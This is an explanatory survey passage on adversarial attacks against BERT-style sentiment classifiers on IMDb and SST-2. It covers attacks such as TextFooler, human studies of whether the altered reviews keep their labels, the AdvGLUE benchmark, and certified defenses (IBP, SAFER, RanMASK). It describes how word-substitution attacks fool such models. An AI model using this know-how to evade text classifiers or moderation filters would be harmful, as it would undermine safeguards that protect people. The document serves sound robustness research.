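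By contrast, in the experiment that the paper does assign to SST-2, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on 100 sentences from 48% to 3%. It succeeded on 45 of the 48 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, a rate of 93.75%. This does not confirm Yoo and Qi's similar rate of 91.6% for BERT on MR, because 48% is about what random guessing would give on two balanced classes. Apparently, either this BERT had not learned the task or something had gone wrong with its labels, so its loss of accuracy does not show how well a working SST-2 classifier would withstand the attack.

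## Whether an altered review keeps its label

The scores in the previous section all treat a flipped prediction as the model's mistake. That step depends on three premises:

- The label on the original text was right.
- The edit left the text's sentiment as it was.
- A reader would still accept the altered text as something a person might write.

If the original label was wrong, the attack may have changed the model's prediction from wrong to right. If the edit turned praise into mockery, the new prediction is correct. If the text has become gibberish, the model may well have made a mistake, but on an input that perhaps nobody would send.

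### Wrong and doubtful labels in IMDb

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets, including the 25,000 IMDb test reviews. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they used a program to select examples for people to read.

The program uses a method called confident learning, which starts from a classifier's predictions on reviews that were not in its training data. For each label, it averages the probability that the classifier gives that label across the reviews that carry it. If the average for "positive" is 0.85, a review labelled negative is suspect when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.85. The program estimates the total number of wrong labels from the number of suspect reviews. It then flags that many reviews,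 starting with those where the classifier gives the other label the highest probability.

On IMDb, the program flagged 1,310 reviews. Five paid workers judged each one, and Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. That gave 725 errors, or 2.90% of the test set. But a majority agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of these reviews, and the workers reached no majority on the other 552. So the workers clearly rejected about 0.7% of the test labels, and another 2.2% were doubtful.

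Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, had the same 1,310 reviews checked again. They had noticed that some workers spent implausibly little time on each text, so they added stricter controls.

| Workers' verdict | Northcutt and colleagues | Chong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for a different label | 173 | 183 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 |
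| Original label upheld | 585 | 769 |

The second check reduces the total to 541 reviews, or 2.2% of the test set. A majority chose a different label both times for only 105 reviews, so even the apparently clear errors depend partly on who reads the reviews.

Both totals leave out wrong labels that the program never flagged. Chong and colleagues also ranked the test reviews by how badly a stronger pretrained model predicted their labels. Of the reviews at the top of that ranking, 69% had wrong or doubtful labels, compared with 41% of the reviews that confident learning picked. If both lists were equally long, the ranking found about 900 such reviews, or 3.6% of the test set.

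One of the reviews they print has a positive label but ends with "So the form was good, but the content pretty horrible." Another has a negative label but ends with "Definitely would recommend." The people who wrote these reviews may have clicked the wrong star rating or used the scale in their own way.

Errors on this scale can't explain why BERT's accuracy fell by almost 80 points under attack, but they matter more when two models have similar scores. Chong and colleagues added 5% wrong labels to IMDb, then chose the best of 40 training runs by its score on the validation data with these errors. The chosen model scored 90.1% on the test set with the added errors and 94.2% on the one without them, where nine other runs did better. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that label errors in a benchmark can also hide the remaining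 failures of newer language models. On IMDb, many of the remaining "errors" of a classifier with 97% clean accuracy could be errors in the labels.

### Borderline sentences in SST-2

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for SST-2, but its labels come from only three readers per phrase, and many sentences have scores close to a cutoff.

If the variance of 9.7 that Socher and colleagues report describes ratings of the same phrase, the average of three ratings has a standard error of √(9.7 / 3), or roughly 1.8 slider positions, which is about 0.075 on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a sentence would average 0.65 if a very large number of people rated it. The average from a panel of three would fall below 0.6, among the neutral sentences that SST-2 excludes, about a quarter of the time. It would almost never fall below 0.4, where the negative class begins. Most doubtful labels in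 SST-2 are therefore probably on sentences that another panel would have called neutral.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which evaluates several attacks on short Yelp reviews, notes that sentences from film reviews can be ambiguous. An attacker needs only a mild change of tone to flip a model's prediction on such a sentence, and readers may also judge its sentiment differently after the change.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe two ways to handle honest disagreement among annotators. The simpler way is to discard the ambiguous examples. The other is to keep them and either ask the model to predict the distribution of readers' answers or accept any answer that trustworthy readers support. The treebank's slider ratings would be a starting point for either approach, but IMDb reviews would first need ratings from new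 readers.

### What readers thought of the edits

The papers that introduced the best-known attacks claimed that the edits do not change a text's correct label. Jin and colleagues said that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose. Alzantot and colleagues reported a study in which people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

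In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). This is a more direct test than asking whether two texts are similar, because long texts that differ in a few words will look similar to almost anyone, even if one of those words reverses the point. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

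In one successful attack on MR, a set of short review snippets, TextFooler changed praise for a film that delivers "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. This is counted as an error, although most readers would probably also call the altered version negative.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between a word and its substitute and to 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, levels at which people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. (They give TextFooler's original minimum for words as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7.) They also rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The table compares the two versions' attacks on BERT.

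| Measure | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, stricter | MR, TextFooler | MR, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Texts with added grammatical errors | 52.8% | 0% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Readers' accuracy at spotting altered texts | not tested | not tested | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attack success rate | 85.0% | 13.9% | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Readers who guessed at random would spot half of the altered texts, so the stricter attack's texts still look slightly odd, but much less so than the original attack's. The stricter attack also succeeds far less often. With the clean accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported for BERT, robust accuracy under the stricter filters would be about 78% on IMDb and 77% on MR, instead of 13.6% and 11.5%.

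The filter on individual words accounts for most of the drop. With only the other two filters in place, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews and 52.9% of MR snippets. Replacing one word in a long review probably changes the vector for the whole text so little that the altered review passes even a threshold of 0.98.

Morris and colleagues also compared the two attacks' search methods under the same filters on MR, a comparison the original papers had left open. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search (95.0% against 91.1% with loose filters, 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones) but needed at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser filters.

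The surviving attacks still show real faults in the model. In one of them, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's prediction.

### Meaning and sentiment are different tests

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) conclude in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They tested TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on news items and short Yelp reviews, not on SST-2 or IMDb, but these attacks work the same way on those datasets too.

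Workers saw 100 replacements from each attack, with the surrounding words, before and after the change. They rated whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The share of replacements that scored above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is valid. If a share *p* of all replacements is valid, they estimate that an attack changing *i* words has a *p*ⁱ chance of being valid. For TextFooler, that gives 24% for one word, about 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words that attacks change, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid.

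Multiplying the probabilities assumes that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues accept that they aren't, but think their estimate of the share of valid attacks is if anything too high, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. It could also be too low. If every replacement were acceptable in 24% of the texts and none were acceptable in the rest, the share of valid replacements would be the same, but 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words each changed. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate, and the headline range of 96% to 99% is less precise than it looks.

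A bigger problem for sentiment benchmarks is that an edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment. Replacing "slow" with "confusing" in a complaint about the plot, for example, changes the complaint but keeps it negative. *Elephant in the Room* tested whether the sentiment stayed the same by having people judge it. They gave about 86% of the unaltered Yelp reviews their original label, gave 6% the opposite label and could not decide on 7%. For reviews altered by TextFooler at its strongest setting, the shares were about 69%, 21% and 10%.

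About 31% of the attacked reviews lost their label, but 14% of the untouched ones had no reliable label to begin with, so the attack itself accounts for roughly 17 percentage points. This is enough to distort a benchmark. The 96% figure is much higher mostly because it comes from asking whether every replacement keeps the meaning, while the 31% comes from asking whether the whole text still sounds positive or negative.

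Hauser and colleagues also found that the standard implementation of TextFooler's sentence filter lets the meaning drift, because it compares each new version with the latest altered one. When they kept the thresholds but always compared with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on the news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on the Yelp reviews. They criticised Morris and colleagues' thresholds for discarding many substitutions that readers had accepted. If they are right, the success rates of 13.9% and 10.6% underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

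### AdvGLUE: filtering by people

A similarity score only approximates a reader's judgment. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human readers to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts from five GLUE tasks. For SST-2, they started from the whole GLUE development set and attacked each sentence in several ways, using BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models as targets. The hidden test set has 1,420 SST-2 items.

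| How the item was made | Items |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 204 |
| Misspellings from TextBugger | 197 |
| SememePSO | 175 |
| BERT-Attack | 91 |
| CompAttack, which combines several kinds of word change | 64 |
| Three attacks that rework the sentence structure | 211 |
| Added distractions, such as random web addresses | 320 |
| Hand-written templates from CheckList, a testing toolkit | 158 |

Most examples had to pass two rounds of filtering. In the first, automatic round, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an example only if it fooled all three targets. They also rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept only the sentence-level attacks with the highest similarity scores. In the second round, five workers labelled each remaining text, which was kept if at least four agreed on the original label. To qualify, workers had to label at least 17 of 20 practice sentences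 correctly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues left the distractions and templates out of the human round because they considered them valid by construction. These make up 478 of the 1,420 items in the SST-2 test set, about a third.

For SST-2, the two rounds together removed an average of 85.8% of the successful attacks. This average slightly understates the typical reduction because one of the eight attack methods rarely fooled a model and lost only 60% of its few successes. The other seven lost between 86.6% and 90.7%. TextFooler's success rate on sentences that were originally classified correctly fell from 95.4% before filtering to 9.0% after it.

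Across all tasks, roughly a third to a half of the generated texts that reached human readers kept their labels, according to the breakdown given by Wang, Xu and colleagues. That breakdown doesn't support their summary, which says that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, often because a text that fooled one model didn't fool the others, which has nothing to do with whether a person can read it. Of the examples that people did see, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label.

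When the benchmark was released, ALBERT scored highest of the ordinary models on SST-2, at 66.8%. T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored between 57.9% and 60.6%, and BERT scored 33.0%. Of three training methods meant to improve robustness, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score from 58.5% to 61.7%, but SMART and InfoBERT lowered it to 50.9% and 47.6%.

AdvGLUE scores differ from robust accuracy as defined earlier because most of the test items are attacks that had already fooled a BERT and a RoBERTa. Wang, Xu and colleagues discarded the attacks that failed. A new BERT with a different random seed will therefore do badly on these items, even worse than guessing. The benchmark is useful for comparing models on the same difficult sentences, but its scores don't show how often an attack on an ordinary sentence would succeed.

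### "Smaller funny"

The project's website, *The Adversarial GLUE Benchmark*, gives the SST-2 example "this clever idea is far less funny than the original", which is labelled negative. When the attack replaced "less" with "smaller", the model changed its prediction to positive.

"Far smaller funny than the original" is ungrammatical, but a patient reader can still work out that the film is less funny than the original. "Far" and "than" indicate a comparison, "smaller" suggests less, and the opening "In execution" suggests that the clever idea went wrong. Someone reading quickly sees "clever" and "funny" but no word of complaint, and may well answer "positive", as the model did.

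If this example passed the benchmark's human filter, at least four of five workers still called it negative, though they may not have accepted the sentence as normal writing. On the filtered SST-2 texts, a randomly chosen worker matched the majority 87% of the time. Since every label had at least four of five votes, this implies that roughly two thirds of the retained texts had one dissenter.

Other examples on the site have clearer labels. In one, a film's primitive force seems to "bybble up" instead of "bubble up". The typo is easy to correct, and the sentence is positive even if the reader doesn't correct it. In a template example, the writer thinks a film is perfect but used to find it annoying. The model labelled this ordinary sentence negative, which is clearly a mistake. All three examples count equally in a benchmark score, though they differ greatly as evidence that a model interprets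 text badly.

### Who would send such a text

Hauser and colleagues attribute the attacks' success mainly to "feeding poor data to the model". But a classifier on a public website constantly receives poor data, some of it from people trying to deceive it. Someone who wants to get abuse past an automatic filter doesn't care about grammar, as long as the target understands the insult.

This reply works only if readers can still recover the original message. Someone who wants a text to count as positive and doesn't care what readers take from it doesn't need an attack, because they can write a positive text. The "sappy motorbike" review is therefore still a poor test, whoever wrote it.

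Morris and colleagues therefore recommend choosing filters to fit the attacker. The table's uses for plagiarism, misspelling and pirated documents come from them, and the other entries extend the idea to film reviews and AdvGLUE's filters.

| Filter | Where it fits | Where it is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or sentiment | The sender wants people to get the original message | Hardly anywhere |
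| Correct grammar | A plagiarised essay that must pass as competent writing | Abuse or spam |
| Few changed characters | Misspellings that readers correct in their heads | Paraphrases |
| No visible sign of tampering | Fake reviews that a moderator will read | Pirated documents, whose readers know about the changes and don't mind |
| Success against several models | A sender who can't query the target and has to practise on other models | A sender who can query the target freely |

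Preserving meaning is harder for a synonym-swapping attack than passing the grammar filter. When Morris and colleagues switched off the grammar checker in their strict attack, its success rate on MR rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%.

The strict attack didn't include misspellings, which may affect labels differently. Before any filtering, AdvGLUE's workers agreed with one another far more about TextBugger's SST-2 sentences than about those of any other attack. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, TextBugger scored 0.50 and the others scored between 0.12 and 0.29. The objection that attacks destroy the label is therefore weakest for misspelt text, which is also the easiest kind for a person trying to get past a filter to write by hand.

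## Guaranteed accuracy within a set of permitted changes

A search can miss a harmful change, so accuracy under attack may overstate a classifier's true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy errs the other way. It is the share of examples that the classifier gets right and for which a proof, or a statistical test with a stated error rate, rules out every permitted change that would make it wrong. A proof can also fail on a text that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy leaves some robust examples uncounted. For the same classifier, texts and permitted changes,

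certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

When sentences are short and few changes are permitted, researchers can sometimes calculate the exact accuracy by running the classifier on every permitted version of each sentence. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this for the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 permitted versions, and the sentence with the most has more than 1.4 million.

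One of their networks, trained on attacked texts, classified 74.9% of the sentences correctly under HotFlip, a fast attack that swaps characters or words. Under the exhaustive check, it classified only 25.8% correctly. For about half of the test sentences, HotFlip missed a combination of typos that made the network misclassify the sentence.

Checking every version soon becomes impossible. It was already too slow for Huang and colleagues with four typos, and a typical IMDb review has about 10³¹ versions under the synonym rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). A guarantee for texts of that length has to cover all the versions at once.

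### Carrying a box through a network

Both papers adapted interval bound propagation (IBP) from computer vision. IBP replaces each number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it, whichever permitted changes the attacker makes. In an invented example, a classifier represents each word by a pair of numbers and adds the pairs for the text "great film". The attacker may replace "great" with "terrific" or "good", and "film" with "movie".

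| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| terrific | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Box for the first word** | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| **Box for the second word** | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| **Sum of the two boxes** | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

Call the two sums *a* and *b*, and suppose that the final linear layer calculates

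score for "positive" = 2*a* − 0.5*b*

score for "negative" = −*a* + *b*

The lowest possible positive score combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The highest possible negative score is −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3. Since 0.75 is greater than 0.3, the classifier is certain to label all six versions of the text positive. Establishing this does not require running it on any of them.

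If the attacker can also use "decent", with the numbers 0.4 and 0.2, the lowest positive score drops to 0.35 and the highest negative score rises to 0.5, so the certificate fails. All eight versions are still classified as positive. The smallest margin is for "decent movie", which scores 0.45 for positive and 0.3 for negative. The certificate fails because the box around the first word includes the point (0.4, 0.4), which doesn't belong to any of the four words.

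Larger networks repeat the calculation layer by layer. Between linear layers, they usually apply a function that never reverses the order of two numbers, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Applying this function to both ends of a range therefore gives the new range. The slack in the boxes carries over from one layer to the next and usually grows.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising

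(1 − *κ*) × ordinary error + *κ* × upper limit on the error after any permitted change

They started with each box shrunk to a single point and enlarged it gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five points. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that each box fits more tightly around a word and its substitutes. Without this layer, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out reviews.

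### Any number of synonyms in an IMDb review

Jia and colleagues based their permitted changes on the near-synonyms used in Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. The attacker may change every word at once, but the allowed substitutes depend only on the original review, so replacements can't build on one another. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb test reviews.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
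|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With IBP | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The last row leaves little uncertainty about the model's true robust accuracy, because at most eight of the 1,000 reviews survived the attack without being certified. In the middle row, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because IBP gives loose bounds for networks that weren't trained with it. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is easy to attack.

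Obtaining the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. An LSTM did worse than the convolutional network, with 63.0% certified accuracy after IBP training. Calculating the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

A much simpler way to get a guarantee is to make the classifier treat all neighbouring words as the same word. Jia and colleagues considered this and found that near-synonyms form long chains, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

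### Three changes in a treebank sentence

Using a separate box for each word suits an attacker who may change every word. If the attacker may change only three, the boxes are far too large, because they include texts in which every word has been replaced. Huang and colleagues instead start from all versions with exactly one change, each of which is a displacement from the original text in the space of word vectors. Making three changes adds three displacements together, and their sum equals the average of the same displacements after each is tripled. The shape spanned by the original text and all the tripled displacements therefore contains every version with up to three changes. The first layer of the network only has to process the corners of this shape, and ordinary interval calculations cover the remaining layers.

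The table gives their results for convolutional networks with one convolutional layer. "Attacked texts" means training with HotFlip.

| Up to three changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Typing errors | Attacked texts | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Typing errors | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
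| Synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms | Attacked texts | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The last column gives the true robust accuracy from the exhaustive check, not the share of examples that IBP could certify. Huang and colleagues chart the certified shares, which are close to the exhaustive results for networks trained with IBP.

IBP training is clearly worth the loss of clean accuracy for typing errors, but the case for using it against synonym changes is much weaker. There, it adds 1.9 points of true robust accuracy compared with training on attacked texts and loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. The set of permitted synonym changes was also small, with at most 5,136 versions of any sentence, and even the ordinary network classified every version correctly for 69.8% of sentences. Replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud" turned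 one negative prediction positive, an error that the exhaustive check found and HotFlip missed.

These networks are very small by later standards, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with more layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirmed this for BERT, where the ranges were so wide by the last layer that IBP gave no usable result.

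### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it uses only the network's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a review and replaces each word in each copy with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words, which includes the word itself. A base classifier such as BERT labels the copies, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to BERT's prediction on the original review.

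Suppose an attacker replaces "great" with "terrific". The copies of the attacked review now draw that word from the set for "terrific" instead of the set for "great". If the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, 95% of the draws could have come from either set. If the attacker also replaces a second word, and its set shares 90 of 100 words with its substitute's set, the overlap falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. In the worst case, the other 14.5% of copies all switch from the right label to the wrong one, which cuts the right label's lead by 29 points. The prediction is therefore safe if the right label was ahead by more than 29 points.

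To cover every possible attack, Ye and colleagues take the permitted synonym with the smallest overlap for each word and multiply these overlaps across the whole review. A word in a small group of linked synonyms has exactly the same set as its substitutes, so replacing it doesn't reduce the product. Only words in groups of more than 100 words reduce it. If every word did, the product would quickly approach zero in a long review.

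Nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 at random and add a safety margin to the required lead to allow for chance. With two labels the margin is about 4.6 points, which raises the required lead in the example from 29 to 33.6. A review that doesn't meet the original condition has at most a 1% chance of passing this stricter test. That 1% is the risk from the random draw of copies, not the share of attacks that will succeed. A working system also has to estimate its votes from a limited number of copies, so it could still give the wrong answer by chance on an attacked review where the vote is nearly tied.

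On IMDb, Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word with any word whose vector had a similarity of at least 0.8. Their certified accuracy was 87.35% with BERT and 81.16% with a convolutional network, while Jia and colleagues' method reached 79.74%. Ye and colleagues report testing on 1,250 reviews, but none of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of reviews, so they may be averages over several runs. They do not report the clean accuracy of the smoothed BERT.

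They do report it for the convolutional network, where it depends on how many related words each set may contain.

| Largest set of related words | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, which makes certificates easier to obtain. But the sets are built by following chains of synonyms, like the one that linked "good" to "terrible" in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, so a very large set probably mixes praise with criticism. *Causal Intervention* (2022) criticizes SAFER's sets for the same reason. It reports 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDb for its own method, 7.2% ahead of the best competitor. If SAFER was one of the competitors, it scored far below the 87.35% reported in its own paper, presumably because the settings differed.

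### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER requires the attacker's synonym list in advance. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement with RanMASK, which hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text and takes a vote over the model's predictions for the copies. If all the words that an attacker changed are hidden, the copy is identical to one made from the original text, whatever the attacker wrote in those places. BERT and RoBERTa classify such copies fairly well because they were trained partly to predict hidden words.

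Take a sentence of 20 words with 80% of them hidden, so that four stay visible. If the attacker changes two words, at least one of them is visible in

1 − (16 × 15) / (20 × 19) = 36.8%

of the copies. Suppose the classifier labels 82% of the original's copies correctly. If the attacker could turn all 36.8% into wrong votes, the right label would be left with 45.2% and lose.

In the journal version, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a less strict test. Some of the copies the attacker can affect were already wrong, so the test subtracts only the share that was right. They set this share, *β*, equal to the overall share of correct copies, here 82%. The right label then keeps 82 − 0.82 × 36.8 = 51.8% of the vote, and the sentence counts as certified.

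The reasoning is sound if *β* is known for the words the attacker changes. But Zeng and colleagues justify their value of *β* with an average over randomly chosen words, and an attacker won't choose at random. If "love" is the only sign of approval in a sentence, the classifier is most likely to be right on the copies that leave "love" visible. *β* is therefore higher than average for that word, and the test is too lenient for the words where an attack would do the most damage.

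They tested RoBERTa on 1,000 SST-2 sentences, using 5,000 copies of each and a stated confidence of 95%. The last column below gives the largest number of changed words for which they certified at least half of the sentences, counting misclassified sentences as failures.

| Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Published number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| 60% | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
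| 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 49.6% | none |

On this basis, Zeng and colleagues say they can certify more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change of two words. The published numbers of changed words appear to be one too high. With 30% of the words hidden, a single changed word stays visible in about 70% of the copies. If the classifier gives all those copies the wrong label, that label wins the vote, so no sentence can pass the test for one changed word at that setting, however good the classifier is.

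The likely cause is in the paper's printed algorithm. It tests zero changed words, then one, then two, and when a test fails, it returns the number that failed instead of the last number that passed. If the program used in the experiments did the same, the best settings certify half of the sentences against one changed word, not two. A guarantee against one or two changed words covers a much larger share of an SST-2 sentence than of an IMDb review (discussed in a later section).

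The paper's attack tests used the version that hides 30% of the words. TextFooler, which can change more than one or two words, reduced this version's accuracy from 92.7% to 12.9%. An undefended RoBERTa had 5.4% accuracy under the same attack. Using a language model to help choose which words to hide raised the defended model's accuracy under attack to 23.4%.

Two 2025 papers extend smoothing. *CluCERT* applies it to large language models by both hiding words and replacing words with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* uses random deletion at an adaptable rate. Copies made by deletion don't have to be the same length as the original, so this approach could in principle also cover inserted words, which RanMASK and the synonym methods leave out.

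### Outside the list

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that they cover only the permitted changes. The certificate for "great film" in the example above allows only "terrific", "good" and "movie" as substitutes, so it doesn't apply to "great little film", "a film I'd happily see again" or a synonym missing from the list. Ye and colleagues used SAFER with BERT to certify 87.35% of IMDb reviews, but when Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against SAFER with BERT in their 2021 benchmark, its accuracy was 39.5%. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues gave the attacker a different synonym list. Ye and colleagues had already named attacks from outside the list as a problem for future work.

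La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that this is the wrong kind of robustness for language. They propose choosing a linguistic rule, such as negation, and generating texts that follow it and have known labels. A model is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on these texts is at most a small amount *τ* below its ordinary accuracy. The new texts can differ from the original in any number of words and can have a different label. One of their templates produces sentences like "This thriller movie is not very bad", labelled positive.

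They trained small networks on SST-2 with and without IBP, 20 of each kind, and tested them on such templates. IBP training reduced a fully connected network's accuracy on sentences with mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy on negation from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A BERT model with no robustness training scored 79% on negation.

This experiment is weaker evidence against certified training than it looks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska let each number in a word vector vary by at most 0.01, while the whole set had a diameter of about 3.17. Ranges that small probably include few real synonyms, so the networks were never trained for the kind of guarantee that Jia and colleagues gave. Regardless of the experiment, though, a proof about synonyms doesn't require the classifier to understand "not".

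Jia and colleagues had already conceded this in 2019, when they called robustness to word substitutions a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language. That is the best available reply, and it holds up well for real synonyms. A classifier that changes its prediction when "found" becomes "discovered", as their ordinary network did, has failed at something basic, however well it handles negation. Certified accuracy also has a practical advantage over accuracy under attack, because a weak search for adversarial changes can't inflate it.

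The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the listed substitutes preserve a review's sentiment. Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from Alzantot and colleagues, whose altered texts scored only 2.70 out of 5 for preserved meaning when Morris and colleagues had readers rate them. If a listed "synonym" changes the sentiment, a model that classified both versions correctly would change its answer, and this would count against its guaranteed accuracy.

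This problem is most extreme in RanMASK because it permits any replacement. Zeng and colleagues exclude changes that alter the correct label from their definition of an attack, but their calculation doesn't use that exclusion. One of their example sentences is "A worthwhile way to spend two hours." If the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to classify it as positive after any one-word change, that guarantee also covers changing "worthwhile" to "worthless".

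## Edits that change the meaning, and transfer to other reviews

A sentiment classifier's prediction should stay the same when an edit preserves the sentiment and change when an edit reverses it. Attacks and certificates test only for stability, but a classifier that still predicts "positive" after "worthwhile" is changed to "worthless" is stable and wrong. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each kind of edit. Shortening "What is the matter?" to "What's the matter?" should not affect the prediction, while changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" should reverse it.

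A classifier can do well on one kind and badly on the other, even on the same review. One IMDb reviewer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper", but "felt quite sick by the end". A crude classifier that labels a review negative whenever it contains "bad" or one of its listed synonyms, and positive otherwise, would get this review right, even though "bad" describes the newspaper's opinion and the classifier ignores "sick", which describes the reviewer's own reaction.

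| Version of the review | Right label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Negative |
| "bad" → "poor", "sick" → "ill" | Negative | Negative |
| "tolerant" → "amused", "sick" → "happy" | Positive | Negative |

No listed synonym can change the classifier's prediction here, so the review would be certified as robust to those substitutions. The edit in the last row comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020).

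Such edits are hard to automate. Swapping a word for its opposite works on "I love pizza", but replacing "tolerant" with "intolerant" leaves the film review as negative as before. Gardner and colleagues point out that a program able to change a text's correct label would usually have to be good at the task already. The main tests of this kind on IMDb therefore use edits written by people.

### Reviews rewritten by paid workers

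Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews. The revised text had to fit the new label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. They excluded the longest fifth of the reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each one, at 65 cents a review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. They dropped 60 reviews because neither revision was good enough, which left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

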